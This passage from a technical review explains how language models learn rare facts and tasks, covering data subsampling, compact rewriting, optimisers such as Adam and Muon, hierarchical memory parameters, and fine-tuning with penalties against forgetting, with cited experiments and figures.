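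The thresholds that Gu and colleagues found for invented biographies suggest that discarding some of the biographies could help a model learn the rest. If the collection keeps the same mixing ratio, discarding half the people doubles each remaining person's share of the training data. By the law the researchers measured, this should help about as much as making the model 1.8 times larger.

They tested this on a 410-million-parameter model with a collection of 1.28 million people, a mixing ratio of 20% and 32 billion training tokens.

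| People kept | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 50 | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | about 80 | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | about 90 | 39.8% |
| 50% | about 100 | 37.5% |
| 25% | about 200 | 23.5% |

The accuracy seems to cover all 1.28 million people, including the discarded ones, because 23.5% is close to the most a model could score after training on a quarter of them. If so, the model in the last row learned about 93% of the details it was shown, and the model trained on 56.25% of the people learned about 70%. Training on 62.5% of the people reduced each biography's share by only a tenth, yet the model learned almost nothing. The researchers repeated few of their runs, so it is uncertain exactly where this drop occurs.

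The model failed to learn the full collection because the biographies had too small a share of the data to compete with the web text. Discarding people also gives each remaining biography more exposures, but that doesn't explain the improvement, because the same model's accuracy on the full collection stayed near zero even after about 200 exposures per biography. The model also had enough capacity, since the details of all 1.28 million people would take up only about 7% of what a model of this size can store.

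General ability fell only slightly in the three successful runs. Their average accuracy on five general benchmarks was about 56.3%, compared with 57.4% for a model trained on web text alone. Gu and colleagues treated a drop of more than 2 points as unacceptable. Raising the mixing ratio of the full collection to 30% caused a larger drop than that, and the model still learned almost none of the biographies.

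The same method worked in continued training of a 1-billion-parameter model. At a ratio of 20%, accuracy was 0.4% with 2.56 million people and 33% with half of them. Doubling the ratio instead damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text so quickly that the researchers stopped the run early, at an accuracy of 4.7%.

Unlike subsampling, compact rewriting can make facts more frequent without discarding any of them. Gu and colleagues added short lines containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation to Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people. They kept the mixing ratio at 10%, so these lines displaced some of the longer text. When the lines amounted to 10% of the original collection's tokens, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. Benchmark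 accuracy fell by 1.8 points, compared with 1.6 for the unmodified biographies.

The 20-fold increase starts from a low base, and the simpler format may have contributed along with the higher share. Details that the short lines leave out become rarer. At 30%, the original text's share falls by almost a quarter, which could push some of those details below the frequency needed to learn them.

### Repetition without new evidence

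Subsampling works by repeating fewer examples more often. This can be enough for an arbitrary fact, because one example contains the whole fact, but learning a rule may take many different examples. In the sparse parity problems described earlier, suppose that 6 of 20 input bits determine the answer. There are 38,760 possible combinations, and each new example eliminates about half of the wrong ones that remain, so about 38 are left after 10 examples. Repeating the same 10 examples eliminates no more, because every remaining combination already fits all of them.

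Repetition can still make training faster. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on this parity problem with either all of the roughly one million possible inputs or a random sample of 16,384. Each training step used every input in the network's dataset. The network trained on the small sample succeeded after 1,500 steps, while the one trained on all the inputs needed more than 2,000. Each step on the small sample also processed far fewer inputs, so training on it used about 100 times less computation.

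The small dataset was a subset of the full one, so it can't have contained more evidence about the rule. Liu and colleagues also gave a small dataset random labels, which contain no information about the rule. Training on this dataset first sped up learning about as much as training first on real labels did.

They trace the effect to the balance between layers. In a two-layer network, the first layer has to find the relevant bits, and the size of the second layer's weights determines how fast the first layer changes. Chance imbalances are larger in a small sample, and they make the second layer's weights grow faster early in training. Choosing better starting weights or separate learning rates for each layer removed much of the difference between small and large datasets, so repetition had been compensating for a poorly balanced network.

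A model trained only on a small sample may fail on new inputs, so for several tasks the researchers began with a small set and then enlarged it. They also studied each task alone. In a mixture, extra repetitions of one rare task take up training that other tasks could have used, so the same speed-up may not occur.

### How Adam helps infrequent words

Under plain gradient descent, a rare word has little influence on the average step. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each parameter separately:

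$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} .$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients and $v$ is a running average of their squares. If every gradient for a parameter becomes 1,000 times smaller, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ shrink equally and the step stays the same. Theorists often replace Adam with sign descent, which uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount.

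Suppose one parameter is used for a word that makes up 10% of the training data, another is used for a word that makes up 0.001%, and both start at a distance of 1 from their best values. With a squared-error loss and the highest learning rate that lets the common word's parameter settle in one step, gradient descent takes about 6,900 steps to halve the rare word's distance. Sign descent with steps of 0.01 brings both parameters to their best values in 100 steps. It can't settle exactly on those values unless the steps shrink, but that matters little early in training.

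In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text with gradient descent and with Adam. They sorted the words by frequency and split them into groups that each made up about a tenth of the data. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the groups with the rarest words, while Adam made progress on every group.

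One experiment tested whether class frequency caused the gap between gradient descent and Adam by altering MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which both optimisers normally reach zero training loss. It kept the 10 original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 classes with 5 images each by stamping barcodes onto copies of the digits. The new classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent hardly improved on them, but Adam learned both the new and the original classes.

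Every step in this experiment used all the images, so the network had no gaps in which to forget the rare classes, but it learned them too slowly. In other experiments, giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped gradient descent, which supports this explanation.

Kunstner and colleagues mainly measured training loss, and a model that fits five training images may still get a sixth wrong. For GPT-2, however, they saw a similar pattern on text outside the training set. They also note that imbalance alone need not slow gradient descent, which can fit all the classes quickly if the inputs for different classes have almost nothing in common.

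Kunstner and Bach calculated how many steps sign descent and gradient descent need in their table model of word prediction. When word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of steps grows roughly with the square root of the vocabulary size for sign descent, and almost in proportion to vocabulary size for gradient descent. For vocabularies of the usual size, sign descent needs about 100 times fewer steps. This advantage depends on the long tail of rare words. If frequencies fall more steeply than under Zipf's law, a larger vocabulary no longer slows gradient descent but still slows sign descent.

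These calculations include every word in every step. In real training, a parameter that only one rare word uses has no gradient between appearances of that word, so Adam's running averages fade. Once the gap is long enough, each new appearance moves the parameter by about the same distance, regardless of the gap's exact length. Adam therefore corrects for the word being one example among thousands in a batch, but 100 appearances still produce only 100 such moves. Adam also doesn't remove the effects of limited width, since Huang and colleagues' narrow networks failed on rare tasks when trained with AdamW.

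### Muon and directions shared by many facts

Adam treats each parameter separately, but a fact in a neural network usually involves many parameters that other facts also use. Muon, a newer optimiser, rescales whole directions in a matrix of gradients. Any such matrix is a sum of perpendicular patterns with different strengths, called singular values, and Muon sets all the non-zero ones to about 1 before it updates the parameters.

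A small example shows why this can matter. Let one fact have a share of 90% and another a share of 10%, and suppose that each involves all four entries of a 2-by-2 matrix. At the start of training, the desired change could be

$$
0.9\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}
+0.1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.4\\0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Gradient descent moves nine times as far towards the common fact as towards the rare one. Every entry of the sum is positive, so sign descent adds the same amount to all four entries. This update has the pattern of the common fact and contains nothing of the rare one. Muon gives both patterns equal strength, so its update is the identity matrix.

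Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, proved a general version of this for a simple model of factual recall. Muon learns all the facts almost equally well if their representations are perpendicular. Adam, which they simplify to sign descent, does so for some representations but learns the facts very unevenly for others.

They then trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, whose frequencies followed a power law. Gradient descent, Adam and Muon all reached near-perfect accuracy on the most common people. Adam did better than gradient descent on the rarest people, and Muon did substantially better than Adam.

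On ordinary web text, Wang and colleagues used Muon for some layers and Adam for the rest, to find out where the benefit arises. These are the losses after 10,000 steps:

| Layers trained with Muon | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Attention layers that choose which tokens to use | 3.89 |
| Attention layers that pass on information, and feed-forward layers | 3.59 |
| All of the above | 3.57 |

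The layers in the third row account for about 94% of the gain, and earlier research had identified them as the main places where transformers store facts. General prediction also improved. A 700-million-parameter model gave similar results.

Muon's advantage over Adam varies widely between studies. In the table, perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss) falls from about 51 to 35. In *HTMuon* (2026), Muon's perplexity was only 1 to 3.5 points lower than Adam's in three comparisons on models with up to about 135 million parameters. The data and training settings differed, so part of the larger gap may reflect how well Adam suited each setup. *HTMuon* also tests a modified Muon that makes the strengths of different directions less equal, which beat the original at every size tested. Giving every direction the same strength is therefore probably not ideal, perhaps because some weak directions are mostly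 noise.

An image experiment in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) is relevant to the shortcuts that Sagawa and colleagues studied. Networks had to recognise a digit by its shape, although its colour usually predicted the digit. Networks trained with Muon learned the shape faster and had better accuracy on the worst group than those trained with gradient descent. But Adam and Shampoo, another optimiser that rescales updates, also produced networks whose internal features contained much more information about shape.

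### What a better optimiser leaves unchanged

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* how much faster Muon could be than gradient descent over a whole training run. With error-free data, gradient descent leaves a fact of frequency $f$ with a loss proportional to $1/(ft)$ after $t$ steps, while Muon reduces the loss exponentially and at the same rate for every fact. When some labels are wrong and frequencies fall as the inverse square of rank, reducing the loss to a tenth takes about 100 times as many steps with gradient descent and about 3 times as many with Muon.

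This theory gives the model as many dimensions as there are facts, so capacity never runs out. It also uses the exact average gradient, as if every batch contained every fact. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, dropped both assumptions. Their model stores facts in a $d$-by-$d$ matrix, and the number of facts can greatly exceed $d$. If $d$ is 1,000 and a fact's frequency falls with its rank to the power 1.5, their formulas give the following rough numbers, leaving out constants and logarithms:

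| | Gradient descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored after one step, unlimited batch | 10 | 10,000 |
| Facts stored after one step, batch of 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Batch size beyond which one step stores no more | about 30 | about 1 million |
| Facts stored after many steps | about 1 million | about 1 million |

Muon gains far more from its first step than gradient descent does, but only if the batch is large enough to contain the rare facts. Both methods have the same long-run limit, because it depends on the number of parameters in the matrix. Kim and colleagues also found, with a simplified update, that the two methods approach this limit at similar speeds once gradient descent has stored more than $d$ facts. In this model, a better optimiser helps when training is too short, but going beyond the limit requires a larger matrix.

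Developers already use Muon in large models. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) describes the changes that made this practical, including weight decay, adjusted step sizes for different parameters and a variant that keeps training stable. But training well at scale doesn't show how well a model learns rare facts. The direct comparison on people who rarely appear in the training data used a 160-million-parameter model, and Muon's advantage could shrink in longer runs if it comes mostly early in training.

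### Reserving parameters for related documents

If common material overwrites what a model has learned about rare subjects, one solution is to keep most documents from updating the parameters that store that knowledge. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) did this at Apple in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*. They sorted 3.2 billion documents by topic into 16 groups, then split each group into 16 smaller ones, and continued until they had four levels. They gave each group at the levels they chose to use its own block of parameters.

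For each document, the model uses a shared core and the blocks for that document's groups, and training updates only those parameters. The third level has 4,096 groups, so each block there trains on one document in 4,096 on average. If every document about a rare element falls into the same group, those documents are about 4,096 times as common in that block's training data as in the whole corpus. The block also receives far fewer updates between one such document and the next.

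A model with 1.4 billion parameters was asked for the atomic numbers of the elements, and it scored 17% on the fifth of elements that appeared least often in its training data. With memory blocks, it scored 83%. The blocks in use at any moment held 153 million parameters, about 10% of the model's size.

The complete bank, however, held 21.1 billion. Together, the core and the bank have about 16 times as many parameters as the original model, so this is a large increase in total capacity, even though little of it is active at once. The model with the bank also trained on another 1.1 trillion tokens. For a 410-million-parameter model, Pouransari and colleagues report controls for the extra training and for the active parameters:

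| Model | Training tokens | Common knowledge | Specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.1 trillion | 52.3% | 40.9% |
| Original, trained for longer | 2.2 trillion | 53.2% | 41.1% |
| With one extra block for all topics | 2.2 trillion | 55.5% | 41.8% |
| With blocks chosen by topic | 2.2 trillion | 56.1% | 45.9% |

The extra block in the third row was as large as the topic blocks in use in the fourth, so neither longer training nor more active parameters explains most of the improvement in specific knowledge. When the researchers prevented the model with the bank from using the one-sixteenth of it that best matched each question, the model's overall accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%, so the bank held much of that knowledge.

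These controls don't separate the effect of protection against forgetting from that of greater total capacity, because only the last model uses the 12.7-billion-parameter bank to answer questions. In a test with a 160-million-parameter core, a bank four times as large raised specific knowledge only from 39.1% to 40.1%, with almost the same number of active parameters. This suggests that the bank's size isn't the only factor. A more decisive test would train the same bank with documents assigned to blocks at random, which would keep the capacity but remove the grouping by topic.

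Atomic numbers need hardly any storage. Llama 3.2 1B, an open model from Meta, gave 96.6% of them correctly without a memory bank, despite being smaller than Apple's 1.4-billion-parameter model. The Apple model's errors must therefore have had a cause other than too little room for a list of elements. Its training data or training method may have given the rare elements too little priority, or training on common documents may have kept erasing what it had learned about them.

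The table also shows no loss of common knowledge. There was a slight loss when the researchers added memory to some finished models without retraining the core. For Qwen 2.5 with 500 million parameters, accuracy on atomic numbers rose from 53% to 90%, but common knowledge fell by 1.8 points. The researchers suspect that their training text was lower in quality than the original model's. The memory bank for the 1.4-billion-parameter core takes up 42 gigabytes of storage, although using it increased the time to generate 40 tokens by only about 5%. Retrieving Wikipedia text improved specific knowledge less than the memory bank did, and in the 410-million-parameter model the two methods worked best together.

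### Teaching a rare task after pretraining

Fine-tuning is the most direct way to make a rare task common, because the task can temporarily make up all the training data, with no gap between examples. Even a small model may learn the task this way, but the concentrated updates can damage what the model learned before.

To test how much of this damage is avoidable, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the kind of text it was trained on before. The penalty doesn't require the old training data, because a language model can generate similar text itself. With the penalty, a model with spare capacity should be able to learn something new and keep its old predictions, while a full model should have to give up some of one or the other.

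Two models with 6 million parameters were trained mainly on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned on Spanish. The first improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the second improved only by losing some of its English. Changing the strength of the fine-tuning penalty only changed how much Spanish the second model gained and how much English it lost.

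In a related experiment, the researchers required models to reach a fixed loss on Spanish while a penalty discouraged them from forgetting English. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target, although those near saturation forgot a great deal of English. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach it within 100 passes over the data. Among models that started with the same English loss, larger ones forgot less. This is good evidence that capacity was the obstacle, since the penalty already discouraged forgetting. However, a single rare fact would need much less capacity than Spanish.

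For models that still have spare capacity, the training method matters more than size. Marek and colleagues found that when training switched from web text to mathematics, larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same initial loss, but the penalty reduced forgetting much more than extra size did. A low learning rate also limited forgetting but required many more steps. Mixing the model's own generated text into the fine-tuning data allowed a high learning rate with little forgetting.

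They also taught Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a chip-design language that is probably rare in its pretraining data. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 200,000 examples improved the model's Verilog but lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. With the penalty on self-generated text, the model learned Verilog and kept almost all of its earlier score.

Those three tests may miss damage to the rarest knowledge. A model's generated text should contain a rare fact about as rarely as its training text did, or less often if the model didn't learn it well. If a fact appears once in 100 million tokens, a sample of 10 million tokens will probably not include it, and the penalty then protects it only indirectly. A developer who fine-tunes a model on one rare task could therefore erase its ability to do others without seeing a change in the general benchmarks.
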